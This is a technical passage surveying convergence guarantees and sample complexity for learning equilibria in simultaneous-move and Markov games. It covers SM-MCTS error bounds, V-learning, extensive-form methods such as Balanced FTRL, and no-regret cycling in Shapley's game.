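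The form of averaging does matter in step 2, which bounds the average of the numbers that the node's learning rules received. In the 2013 algorithm, the node passes this average up to its parent. In SM-MCTS-A, the node passes up the average of the actual payoffs instead, and the proof by Kovařík and Lisý treats the two averages as equal.

A state's average payoff can differ from the mean of the averages its parent's learning rules have received if the averages keep drifting. Suppose a state with value 0.5 has had an average payoff of 0.51 for 10,000 visits, and then gives a payoff of 0 on each of the next 408. Its average falls to 0.49, so it has stayed within 0.01 of the value throughout. But the averages that the parent's learning rules received over all 10,408 visits still have a mean of about 0.51.

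If all averages converge, the difference disappears in the limit. This always happens when ε = 0, so the guarantee of an exact equilibrium still holds. When ε > 0, an error of cε in the averages from the next states can make the two quantities differ by up to 2cε. The error one stage earlier could then be as large as (3c + 1)ε instead of (c + 1)ε. This affects the theorem only for games with three or more stages, because the learning rules receive the actual payoffs at the last stage.

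### Unbiased payoff observations

Plain SM-MCTS can also find an equilibrium if its learning rules avoid the bias in the counterexample. A rule has ε-unbiased payoff observations if, at every node of every game, the plain and weighted averages of the payoffs that follow each pair of actions eventually differ by at most ε, with probability 1. With two players, a payoff's weight is the number of visits on which it was the next payoff due for that pair and the opponent chose their action in the pair. In the counterexample, the two averages differ by 1/4.

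If both players draw their actions independently from fixed distributions, the waiting times do not depend on the payoffs and the observations are unbiased. Learning rules are harder to analyse because their choices depend on earlier payoffs. Exploration keeps the waits short, because the chance that a payoff is still waiting after k relevant visits is at most (1 − γ/K)^k. But the observations can be biased even when the waits are short, as in the counterexample, where no wait is longer than three rounds.

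Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that EXP3 or regret matching has unbiased observations. They suggest testing a rule without a game tree, by giving each pair of actions an arbitrary sequence of payoffs and checking whether the two averages always agree. They suspect this test is too strict, and EXP3 fails it.

Suppose one action always pays 1/2, while the other pays a run of 0s, then a run of 1s three times as long, then a much longer run of 0s, and so on. With γ = 0.2, EXP3 tries the second action on about one visit in ten during the 0s. It continues at this rate for the first third of the 1s, until the second action's estimated total has caught up, and then chooses that action on nine visits in ten. At the end of the 1s, the plain average is about 0.75 and the weighted average about 0.55. The gap returns after every such cycle. But Hannan-consistent players at a later stage would not produce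 this sequence, because their average payoff must settle near the value.

With ε-unbiased observations, the proof for SM-MCTS-A carries over to plain SM-MCTS with a larger constant. Suppose the plain averages from the next states lie within cε of their values. A player's regret at the node, measured with the true values, then has three parts:

- at most (c + 1)ε because the best fixed action in hindsight depends on the weighted averages;
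- at most cε because the payoffs actually received form the plain averages;
- at most ε from the learning rule's own regret.

The total is 2(c + 1)ε. Kovařík and Lisý then treat the player as 2(c + 1)ε-Hannan consistent in the matrix of true values, so the error constant changes from c to 2(c + 1) with each earlier stage. The constant is 1 at the last stage, then 4, 10, 22 and so on, which is 3·2^(d−1) − 2 with d stages left. As before, the possible gain at each stage is twice the error. Summing these gains over all D stages and adding both players' totals, which doubles the sum again, gives a (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε-equilibrium.

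When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. The table lists the published constants, the values of ε at which the resulting bounds reach 1, and the lower bound of 2D that Kovařík and Lisý give for both algorithms.

| Depth D | SM-MCTS-A: 2D(D + 1) | Vacuous from ε = | SM-MCTS: 12(2^D − 1) − 8D | Vacuous from ε = | Lower bound: 2D | Reaches 1 at ε = |
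|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.083 | 20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.017 | 332 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 220 | 0.0045 | 12,196 | 0.00008 | 20 | 0.05 |

EXP3 with exploration rate γ can have a regret of up to γ in the limit. With a typical γ of 0.1, both upper bounds are therefore vacuous for games with two or more stages.

### Games where the error does grow

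Kovařík and Lisý show with a one-player game that the error can grow in proportion to depth. The player faces a chain of D decisions. At every decision except the last, the player can stop and take a payoff, continue, or end the game with 0. At the last decision, the player chooses between 1 and 0. The best play is to continue to the end and choose 1.

Suppose EXP3 makes these decisions with γ = 0.1 and D = 5. At the last decision it picks the worthless action 5% of the time, so reaching that decision is worth 0.95 on average. If stopping one decision earlier gives a payoff slightly above 0.95, EXP3 learns to stop there. Exploration also lowers the average payoff at that decision, so an even smaller payoff for stopping is enough to make EXP3 stop at the decision before it.

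| Decisions left | Payoff for stopping (slightly above) | Average payoff with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.858 | 0.830 |

The player earns 0.83 instead of 1. The loss of 0.17 is close to Dγ/3, because at each decision exploration picks the worthless action with probability γ/3. Averaging makes no difference here. Removing exploration from the final strategy raises the payoff only to 0.858, because the player then stops at the first decision. The loss comes from exploration at later decisions. Kovařík and Lisý suggest that letting the exploration rate depend on the position in the tree might improve the guarantees.

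With many worthless actions at each decision, nearly all exploration is wasted and the loss approaches Dγ. Kovařík and Lisý give 2Dγ for this case, but this disagrees with their own calculation for three actions. A lone player cannot lose more than Dε in this way, because the average payoff stays within Dε of the value.

A player's gain from deviating from the average strategies can reach 2Dε. Suppose two players play matching pennies D times in a row, and the payoff is the share of these stages won. At every state, they repeat the earlier ten-round pattern, in which both have an average regret of 0.1 and player 2 could gain 0.2 by deviating. Each stage counts for 1/D of the payoff, so the regret at each state is ε = 0.1/D. But player 2 can gain 0.2/D at every stage, which adds up to 0.2, or 2Dε. As before, each player needs a Hannan-consistent rule to fall back on if the opponent breaks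 the pattern.

### Is the growth linear?

Kovařík and Lisý leave open whether the error is always at most a constant times Dε. They expect that it is, and suggest that the best bound is 3Dε, or 2Dε after removing exploration. They say they have constructed an example with an error of 3Dε, but do not include it. No later paper appears to have answered the question, and Becker and Sunberg still relied on the bound of 2D(D + 1)ε in December 2025.

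The proof for matrix games suggests an answer, because it works without comparing the players' payoffs with the value of the game. We can avoid that comparison at every stage by using the node's average payoff as the reference point. Let G_d be the most that a best response to the opponent's average strategy can earn above the average payoff at a node with d stages left. Suppose the players use SM-MCTS-A and the average payoff at every node converges.

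1. At the last stage, the best response earns exactly what the best fixed action would have earned, so G₁ is at most ε.
2. At an earlier node, first count each next state at its average payoff. Because the player's regret is at most ε, no action earns more than ε above the node's own average. A best response can also do better than the average in the next state, but by at most G_(d−1). So G_d ≤ ε + G_(d−1), and therefore G_D ≤ Dε.
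3. By the same argument, the opponent's best response pushes the payoff at most Dε below the same average. The average cancels when we add the two amounts, so the exploitability is at most 2Dε.

This bound matches the repeated pennies game, so 2D is the best possible constant when the averages converge. For ten stages, the error is at most 20ε instead of 220ε. An error of 3Dε cannot occur under these conditions, and in a one-stage game it cannot occur at all, because the limit there is 2ε. If the averages keep drifting, step 2 fails because a state's current average may differ from the averages the learning rules received earlier. The question remains open for such cases.

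Plain SM-MCTS with ε-unbiased observations does not need the averages to converge. The regret at a node depends on the weighted averages, which lie within ε of the current plain averages. Every stage except the last therefore adds 2ε instead of ε, so each player's best response is within (2D − 1)ε of the average payoff. The exploitability is at most (4D − 2)ε, or 38ε for ten stages, compared with the published 12,196ε. The published bound grows exponentially because it converts regret into true values at every stage, not because of the search itself.

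### Measured errors and speed

Lisý and colleagues compared regret matching with and without their form of averaging on 100 random games, with 100 runs of each algorithm. They varied the depth, the number of actions and the exploration rate, and drew the final payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1. Both versions approached an equilibrium, but the version with averaging was always slightly slower, and the difference was larger in deeper games.

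They also searched all two-stage games with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1 to find the hardest ones for regret matching. With exploration of 0.05, player 1's exploitability in the two hardest games fell to 0.0119 and 0.0367 after a million iterations. These values equal the losses of an optimal strategy mixed with 5% uniform play, so the algorithm added no error of its own. The theorem allows a total exploitability of 0.6 here, and the linear bound allows 0.2. They found no game in which averaging did better.

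The later experiments by Kovařík and Lisý, published in final form in 2020, used four kinds of game:

- Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for a series of prizes. Both players knew the order of the prizes in advance.
- Oshi-Zumo, in which each player has five coins and the higher bidder pushes a wrestler one step along a board of five positions.
- Random games with the same number of actions at every state.
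- Anti, the game described earlier in which stopping early looks attractive.

The measured gap between the plain and weighted averages at the root shrank towards zero for both EXP3 and regret matching, and it shrank faster with more exploration. Each rule had 50 runs of up to 100 million iterations. The games had depth 5, except for the random games, which had three stages and three actions per player.

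A stricter test used EXP3 on four-card Goofspiel with exploration of only 0.001 and checked whether the gap fell below 0.001. It did for pairs of actions that both players chose regularly, but not for pairs that came up only when both players explored, even after a billion iterations. Those rare pairs matter little because the proof weights each gap by how often the players choose the actions. These results make it likely that both rules are unbiased in ordinary games, but finite runs cannot establish what happens in the limit or in every game.

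Kovařík and Lisý also compared the exploitability of the two algorithms after removing exploration from the final strategies. SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A ended equally close to equilibrium with every rule and exploration rate, but the averaged version was generally slower. The difference was largest in Anti with EXP3, where averaging needed up to ten times as many iterations. Results were similar in Oshi-Zumo with EXP3. With regret matching, the two versions were almost equally fast in every game except Anti. Plain SM-MCTS is therefore the better choice in practice with EXP3 and regret matching, although only the averaged version has been proved to converge with them.

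The final errors were far below the published bounds. Even with exploration of 0.4, the algorithms often found an exact equilibrium in games of depth 5, where the bound for SM-MCTS-A is 24 and therefore vacuous. This happened mainly in Anti and Oshi-Zumo, which have equilibria that require no randomising. In games that require uneven mixing, the error grew with both depth and exploration, and in some games it rose roughly in proportion to the exploration rate. Exploitability always stayed below 2γ times the maximum payoff.

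Kovařík and Lisý tested the effect of depth on random games with three actions per player, using plain SM-MCTS with EXP3 and exploration of 0.2. At depth 6, the final exploitability averaged about 0.25 and was always below 0.3. It is unclear how large this error is relative to the payoffs, because two versions of the paper describe the payoffs differently. In the final version, each pair of actions adds −1, 0 or 1 to the result, so payoffs at depth 6 range from −6 to 6 and an error of 0.25 is about 2% of the range. The 2015 version reports the same error but describes payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which would make the error 25% of the range.

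## How many plays are needed as the game gets longer

The theorems for SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A guarantee that the average strategies eventually come close to equilibrium, but don't bound how many plays this takes. Related methods have such bounds. How fast the required number of plays grows with the length of the game depends mostly on whether different sequences of moves can lead to the same state.

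### Markov games with a fixed horizon

Many of these results concern Markov games with a horizon H, the number of stages in every play. At stage h, both players see the state s and choose actions a and b at the same time. Player 1 receives a payoff r between 0 and 1, and player 2 receives 1 − r. Chance then picks the next state s′ from a distribution that depends on h, s, a and b. The Bellman equations, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, state for such games, are a form of backward induction:

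V_h(s) = value of the matrix game with entries r_h(s, a, b) + E[V_(h+1)(s′)], with V_(H+1) = 0.

The learners do not know the transition probabilities in advance, so they have to discover them by playing.

The players receive payoffs at every stage, so the total lies between 0 and H, and we should judge an error of ε relative to H. States can also recur. If two people play matching pennies ten times and score each round separately, the Markov game needs only one state, while the full game tree has 349,525.

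### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives each player a separate bandit rule for every state at every stage, as in SM-MCTS-A. Each player also keeps an estimate V_h(s) of how much they can still earn from state s at stage h, starting at the highest possible amount, H + 1 − h. When play reaches state s at stage h for the t-th time, the player does the following.

1. Draw an action from the bandit rule's current strategy, receive the payoff r and see the next state s′.
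2. Add the estimate for the rest of the game to get the target r + V_(h+1)(s′).
3. Move the estimate towards the target: V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [r + V_(h+1)(s′) + β_t]. If the result exceeds H + 1 − h, use H + 1 − h instead.
4. Give the target, divided by H, to the bandit rule as the payoff of the action drawn.

The bandit rule can be a version of exponential weights that limits noise as EXP3-IX does. Neither player needs to see the other's actions.

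The bonus β_t is of order √(H³A/t), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the player's number of actions. It raises the estimated values of rarely visited states, so the rules at earlier stages favor actions that lead to them and play keeps returning there. The bonus also keeps the estimates optimistic, meaning that with high probability V_h(s) is at least what the player could earn from s with a best response to the opponent's output strategy.

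The step size α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) gives more weight to recent payoffs. With ten stages, the hundredth target has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. In the earlier example, the first 1,000 payoffs from a later stage were 0 and the rest were 1. A plain average needed another 9,000 visits to reach 0.9, but with these weights and no bonus, about 230 are enough.

### Why errors do not multiply from stage to stage

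An estimate at stage h is a weighted average of earlier estimates at stage h + 1, so it includes their errors. The proof tracks the gap between the optimistic estimate and a matching pessimistic estimate that subtracts the bonuses. The gap at stage h is a weighted average of earlier gaps at stage h + 1, plus noise.

To bound the gaps over all plays, we can ask how much each gap at stage h + 1 counts in total. The target from the i-th visit to a state affects every later estimate there, with a weight that shrinks each time. These weights add up to exactly 1 + 1/H over all later visits. Ignoring a small term for first visits, this gives

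total gap at stage h ≤ (1 + 1/H) × total gap at stage h + 1 + noise.

Going through all H stages multiplies the noise by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below e ≈ 2.72.

In a plain average, the i-th visit has weight 1/t after t visits, so its total weight over time, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + …, grows without limit. Over a million visits, the weights of the first visit add up to about 14. Even if the error on the i-th visit shrinks as 1/√i, the plain average of the errors after t visits is about 2/√t, twice the error on the latest visit. The error therefore doubles at every stage and is 1,024 times as large after ten stages. Under the weights of V-learning, the same errors grow by a factor of only about 1.6 over ten stages.

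But favouring recent payoffs makes the estimates noisier. Jin and colleagues show that the squared weights add up to at most 2H/t, so an estimate may be as noisy as a plain average of t/(2H) payoffs.

### The fifth power of H

After T plays, the exploitability of the output strategies is, with high probability, at most of order √(H⁵SA/T), again ignoring logarithms. Here S is the number of states and A the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. To reach an error of ε, V-learning therefore needs at most on the order of

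H⁵SA/ε² plays.

Two of the five factors of H come from the targets, which range up to H, and one comes from the weights. The other two come from adding up the noise from H stages.

The lower bound for any method is of order H³SA/ε². Jin and colleagues attribute one of the upper bound's two extra factors of H to the step sizes and think a finer regret bound could remove the other. If S stays the same, doubling the length of the game multiplies the upper bound by 32 and the lower bound by 8. These multipliers fall to 8 and 2 if we measure the error as a share of the maximum payoff H.

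Other methods estimate the value of every pair of actions. The best bound that Jin and colleagues cite for them is H³SAB/ε², where the two players have A and B actions. V-learning avoids the product AB, but its bound is smaller only if both players have more than H² actions, which means more than 100 each in a game with ten stages.

### Assembling the output strategy

The guarantee for V-learning applies to a strategy that a player carries out by going back through the record of past plays, not to the plain average of each rule's strategies.

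Suppose the player first draws play 500 at random. The game always starts in the same state, so the player had visited it 499 times before play 500. The player picks one of these visits with probabilities equal to the weights in the value estimate. If that visit was in play 480, the player uses the first-stage strategy from play 480. At the next state, the player picks a visit from before play 480 in the same way and uses the strategy from that play. The player repeats this at each later state, always picking a still earlier play, until the game ends.

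This procedure retraces how the player formed the estimate. The estimate at the start of play 500 was the average of targets from earlier plays, and each target contained the next state's estimate at the time of that earlier play. The drawback is that storage grows in proportion to the number of plays.

Monotonic V-learning avoids this in zero-sum games with a small change that lets a player's estimates fall but never rise. For each state and stage, player 1's output is a single distribution, the weighted average of player 1's strategies up to the last time that player 2's estimate fell. Player 2's output is defined in the same way from player 1's estimates, so the players have to exchange this information at the end. The sample bound stays the same.

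The proof for this version also lets the players check their result. Each player's final estimate at the start is, with high probability, at least what a best response to the other's output would earn. The two players' payoffs always add up to H, so

exploitability ≤ V₁ + V₂ − H,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two final estimates. If they are 5.4 and 5.0 in a ten-stage game, the exploitability is at most 0.4.

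### When the opponent is not a learner

The bound for V-learning assumes that both players use the algorithm. Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner might aim for small hindsight regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed strategy for the whole game. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that achieving this can take exponentially many plays if the learner cannot see the opponent's actions.

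The example resembles a combination lock. Every stage after the start has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions with the same labels. A secret code of H bits determines the right action at each stage. The learner must choose the action that matches the state's label if the code bit for that stage is 0, and the other action if it is 1. The learner wins only if every action is right.

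Before each play, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every stage. A right action leads to the state that matches the coin, and a wrong one leads to the other state. After one mistake, play cannot return to the winning path. The learner sees random labels in either case, so only the final payoff gives information about whether its actions were right. This makes the lock as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H actions.

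Always following the code would win every play, but the learner may have to try on the order of 2^H codes before finding it. Tian and colleagues prove a stronger result, that worst-case regret over T plays is at least on the order of min(√(2^H T), T). Regret keeps growing like this in long runs only if the final payoff is random and the right code is only slightly more likely to win than the others, so that the learner has to try each code many times. With 20 stages, average regret cannot become small until the learner has played on the order of a million times, even though the game has at most two states per stage.

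Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that seeing the opponent's actions is not enough to solve the problem. Their opponent uses one fixed strategy that depends on everything that has happened in the current play. Such an opponent can imitate a decision problem with a hidden state, and some of these problems take about 2^H plays to learn. An opponent without memory can be nearly as hard to learn against if it picks one of H strategies at random before each play.

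The learner can again achieve regret of order √T if the opponent reveals their whole strategy after each play and regret is measured only against strategies that ignore earlier moves. In the lock example, this would reveal the winning path, and hence the code, after one play. Liu and colleagues show that the computation can still be intractable.

Self-play does not require the learner to find the code. The opponent in the lock leaves a winning path open in every play, and missing it adds to the learner's hindsight regret. But the opponent could deny the learner any payoff, so the game's value to the learner is 0, which the learner earns even without winning. In self-play, the same designer chooses both players' rules, so the designer need not prepare for an opponent like the one in the lock. Tian and colleagues point out that their lower bound does not apply to self-play, so proofs about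 self-play can even bound hindsight regret as an intermediate step.

Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner can still aim for the value of the game. Tian and colleagues adapt V-learning to do this, with regret of order H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) over T plays, when T is large. Reaching an average regret of ε then takes about H⁶SA/ε³ plays, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many plays, rather than a hundred times as many.

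This version favours recent payoffs even more strongly. In self-play, the extra weight of 1/H applies only to the gap between the two estimates, which shrinks as the players learn. Against an arbitrary opponent, the weight also applies to the payoffs themselves. These stay the same size, so the original step sizes would give a regret bound that grows in proportion to T.

### Hidden information and sampled plays

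In a game tree, CFR keeps hindsight regret small against any opponent, but its bounds grow with the number of states. This is consistent with the lock example because a tree has a separate state for every history, so a 20-stage lock written as a tree has more than a million states.

The following results assume that each player observes only their own information sets, actions and payoffs during each play. Let X and Y be the players' numbers of information sets, and A and B their numbers of actions at each one. The method of Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, reaches, with high probability, an exploitability of order

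(X√A + Y√B)/√T.

IXOMD needs about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² plays. It divides each observed loss by the probability that the player's own choices lead to that action, after adding a small constant to that probability to limit the noise. The player updates only the information sets along the sampled play and does not need to know the tree in advance.

*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of plays to about (XA + YB)/ε² and proves that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors and powers of H. Its methods use balanced exploration, which chooses each action in proportion to the number of later information sets it leads to.

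Suppose a player makes up to ten decisions in a row. At each one, Left leads to a final information set and Right leads to the next decision, except at the tenth, where Right leads to an eleventh final information set. A player who chooses uniformly reaches each of the last two final information sets with probability 1/1,024, so the estimates there can be over a thousand times the payoff. Balanced exploration chooses Left with probability 1/11 at the first decision, 1/10 at the second, and so on, so it reaches every final information set with probability 1/11. However, it requires the player to know the shape of the tree beforehand.

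Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, determine the remaining powers of H. Their bounds use A_X and B_Y, the players' total numbers of actions over all their information sets. Their Balanced FTRL algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Adaptive FTRL needs one more factor of H but learns the tree's shape as it plays.

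| Method | Order of plays needed, ignoring logarithms | Must know the tree's shape |
|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | H²(X·A_X + Y·B_Y)/ε² | no |
| Monte Carlo CFR with balanced sampling | H⁴(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | yes |
| Balanced OMD (Bai and colleagues) | H³(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | H²(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | no |
| Balanced FTRL | H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | yes |
| Lower bound | H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | – |

The lower bound comes from a bandit problem written as a sequential game. The player chooses one of K actions at the start and then receives the same payoff H times, so the regret is H times the usual √(KT). Each first action leads to its own chain of forced moves, so A_X is about KH, and the regret is of order √(H·A_X·T).

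If every information set must have the same number of actions, A, the factor of H disappears from the lower bound. The hard game then resembles the lock, because the player makes H choices and receives a single payoff that depends on all of them. There are A^H possible sequences, and A_X is of the same order.

### Depth or number of information sets

In these bounds, the number of information sets matters much more than H, and in a full tree it grows exponentially with depth. For repeated matching pennies, the table compares the bound for V-learning, which needs only one state, with the bound for Balanced FTRL on the full tree. It sets ε to a tenth of the maximum payoff H and omits constants and logarithms, so only the growth of each bound is meaningful.

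| Stages | V-learning | Information sets per player in the tree | Balanced FTRL on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 341 | 27,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 349,525 | 14 million |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 367 billion | 7.3 trillion |

V-learning loses this advantage if every history leads to a different state, because S then grows exponentially too. It also requires both players to see the state, so it cannot replace the tree methods in poker.

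The power of H in each method's guarantee may not predict which method works best. Fiegel and colleagues compared their two methods with IXOMD and Balanced OMD in experiments, and all four performed about equally well despite their different guarantees.

Another practical concern is the noise from dividing by the probability of a long sequence of actions. *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having each player collect data with a fixed sampling strategy while the opponent uses their current strategy. The update then needs only the probability of the current action. With balanced sampling, this method needs about H³(A_X + B_Y)/ε² plays.

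With full feedback, the number of rounds needed grows more slowly. Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, prove that the best possible worst-case regret is then of order √(T ln N) for every decision tree, where N is the number of complete plans that differ in actual play. Existing methods already achieved this rate. The lower bound was difficult to prove because plans share decisions, so their payoffs are correlated and the usual proof for independent actions fails.

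The lower bound applies only once T exceeds a constant times (ln N)¹⁴, a restriction the upper bound doesn't have. In the full ten-stage tree with two actions per player, ln N is about 709, so this threshold is on the order of 10⁴⁰ rounds.

For the same tree, A_X is about 699,000, so learning from sampled plays takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as learning with full feedback, ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of H. But a sampled play visits only ten states, while a full pass visits all 349,525. By this rough count, sampling visits about 1/35 as many states in total.

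## Games with more players or without opposed interests

The results so far assume two players with opposed interests. In other games, learners with small regret still approach a weaker kind of equilibrium, but their average strategies can stay far from any Nash equilibrium.

### What small regret guarantees in every game

Suppose n players, each with their own payoff function u_i, play a one-stage game for T rounds. Let μ be the joint distribution of play, which gives each combination of actions the share of rounds in which it came up. Player i's average payoff is then u_i(μ). If player i had used action a throughout, the average would have been u_i(a, μ₋ᵢ), where μ₋ᵢ is the joint distribution of the other players' actions. Player i's average regret is therefore

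r_i = max_a u_i(a, μ₋ᵢ) − u_i(μ).

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by switching to a fixed action chosen beforehand, so no r_i is positive. If every player's regret is at most ε, then μ meets this condition up to ε. As all the regrets go to zero, μ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, although it may keep moving within the set. *Easy as ABCs* (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that CFR, too, guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium in sequential games that are not zero-sum.

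A coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the players' actions are independent under μ, which makes μ the product of their average strategies. Learners randomise independently within each round, so each round's distribution is a product. But the average of many products is generally not the product of the averages. With two players, whose average strategies are x̄ and ȳ, the effect on player 1 is

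gain from deviating alone from (x̄, ȳ) = r₁ + [u₁(μ) − u₁(x̄, ȳ)].

The bracket is the payoff player 1 loses when the correlation disappears. In a zero-sum game, player 2's bracket is the negative of player 1's, so the two cancel in the earlier proof. In other games, both players can lose payoff when the correlation disappears.

### A cycle with no regret and no equilibrium

Lloyd Shapley published the standard example in 1964. Each player chooses A, B or C, and the table shows who wins. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0, and if neither wins, both receive 0.

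| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | neither | player 1 | player 2 |
| **Player 1: B** | player 2 | neither | player 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | player 1 | player 2 | neither |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and earn 1/3 each. Under fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, play can instead cycle through (A, B), (A, C), (B, C), (B, A), (C, A) and (C, B). One player wins in each of these pairs, and the loser is always the next to switch. Each pair is played for a longer run than the one before because the past frequencies rest on more rounds. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) describes Shapley's argument that the lengths of these runs grow exponentially. In continuous time, each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before.

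The averages therefore never converge. At the end of a long run of (A, B), player 1 has played A, B and C in proportions of about 0.41, 0.19 and 0.41, and player 2 in proportions of about 0.28, 0.59 and 0.13.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff received | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| Average payoff of the best fixed action | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| Payoff if both use their average strategies independently | 0.378 | 0.346 |
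| Gain from deviating alone from the average strategies | 0.217 | 0.060 |

Neither player has any regret, yet player 1 could gain 0.217 by deviating from the average strategies. The players have avoided the diagonal, where both earn 0, but if they played independently with the same frequencies, they would reach it about 28% of the time.

Regret matching can end up in this cycle too. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) studies a class of rules that includes regret matching, with the convention that a player without positive regret repeats one fixed action. It proves that in Shapley's game the average strategies almost surely approach either the equilibrium or the hexagon that the averages trace in this cycle. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), multiplicative weights also converges to the cycle.

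If the six pairs came up equally often, the average strategies would be the equilibrium, but only because the game is symmetric. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) breaks the symmetry by changing one payoff. The modified game still has a single equilibrium, but none of the existing regret minimisers tested in the paper found it reliably.

The players earn a total of 1 per round in the cycle, which is more than the 2/3 they would earn in equilibrium.

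### Weight on strictly dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. No Nash equilibrium uses such an action, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a coarse correlated equilibrium can place all its probability on such actions.

In a version of their example, two friends each go to the museum or the station, either on foot or by taxi. Each gets 0.8 if they meet and 0.2 if they don't, minus 0.2 for taking a taxi. Walking to either place is always 0.2 better than taking a taxi there, so both taxi options are strictly dominated.

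Suppose both friends take a taxi to the museum on half the days and to the station on the other half, always choosing the same place. Each earns 0.6 per day. A friend who instead always walked to the museum, or always walked to the station, would meet the other only half the time and earn 0.5. Neither therefore has any regret, although both take a dominated action every day. If they chose independently with the same frequencies, each would earn only 0.3 and could gain 0.2 by walking.

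Regret matching would not get stuck here. It plays only actions with positive regret when there are any. If the largest average regret is ε, every action with positive regret is within ε of the best reply to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated action falls short of the best reply by at least a fixed amount, so regret matching eventually stops playing it.

Rules without external regret can keep playing strictly dominated actions, contrary to the statement in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) that all such rules play them with vanishing probability. For example, each of the two friends could follow their taxi schedule and switch to a Hannan-consistent rule only if the other broke it. Both friends' rules would then be Hannan consistent, but the taxi rides would never stop. A rule without swap regret would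 end them, because swap regret counts the gain from replacing each ride with a walk to the same place.

### Three players with a constant total

Making the payoffs add up to a constant does not prevent cycling once there are three players. We can add a third player to Shapley's game who receives 1 minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, so that the total is always 1. The third player has only one action and therefore cannot have any regret. The first two players face the same game as before, so they can cycle in the same way.

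With three active players, correlation between two opponents can change what a fixed action earns, as in the earlier example of a bet on two coins that always match. Player i's gain from deviating can then also exceed the regret because some fixed action may do better against independent opponents than it did against the correlated ones.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

A better learning rule cannot fully solve the problem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They prove that no smooth, deterministic process of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

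One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a circle, each of whom shows heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player. Player i earns a_i for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and 0 for a match. Player i is indifferent between heads and tails only if the next player shows heads with probability a_i/(1 + a_i). Each player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on the previous player's payoffs.

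1. Start with the game in which every a_i is 1, so that all three players show heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.
2. Changing only a₃ moves player 1's equilibrium probability to some other number y and leaves the other two at 1/2. A convergent process must stand still at this new equilibrium.
3. Player 1's adjustment cannot depend on a₃. Player 1 must therefore also stand still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2. In other words, player 1 never corrects their own deviation from 1/2 while the others stay there.
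4. The same holds for the other two players, so the matrix of derivatives that describes motion near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues then add up to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell require the equilibrium to be stable in the sense that every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

The theorem also applies when the current state is the players' averages so far, as in fictitious play, so averaging does not avoid the problem. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own. Hart and Mas-Colell also point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. They half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium concept or the learning process must involve coordination.

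Uncoupled players can achieve more with randomness and memory. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in single actions, if one exists. These procedures search until they reach an equilibrium, and the result does not guarantee that the search is quick.

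### A topological obstacle

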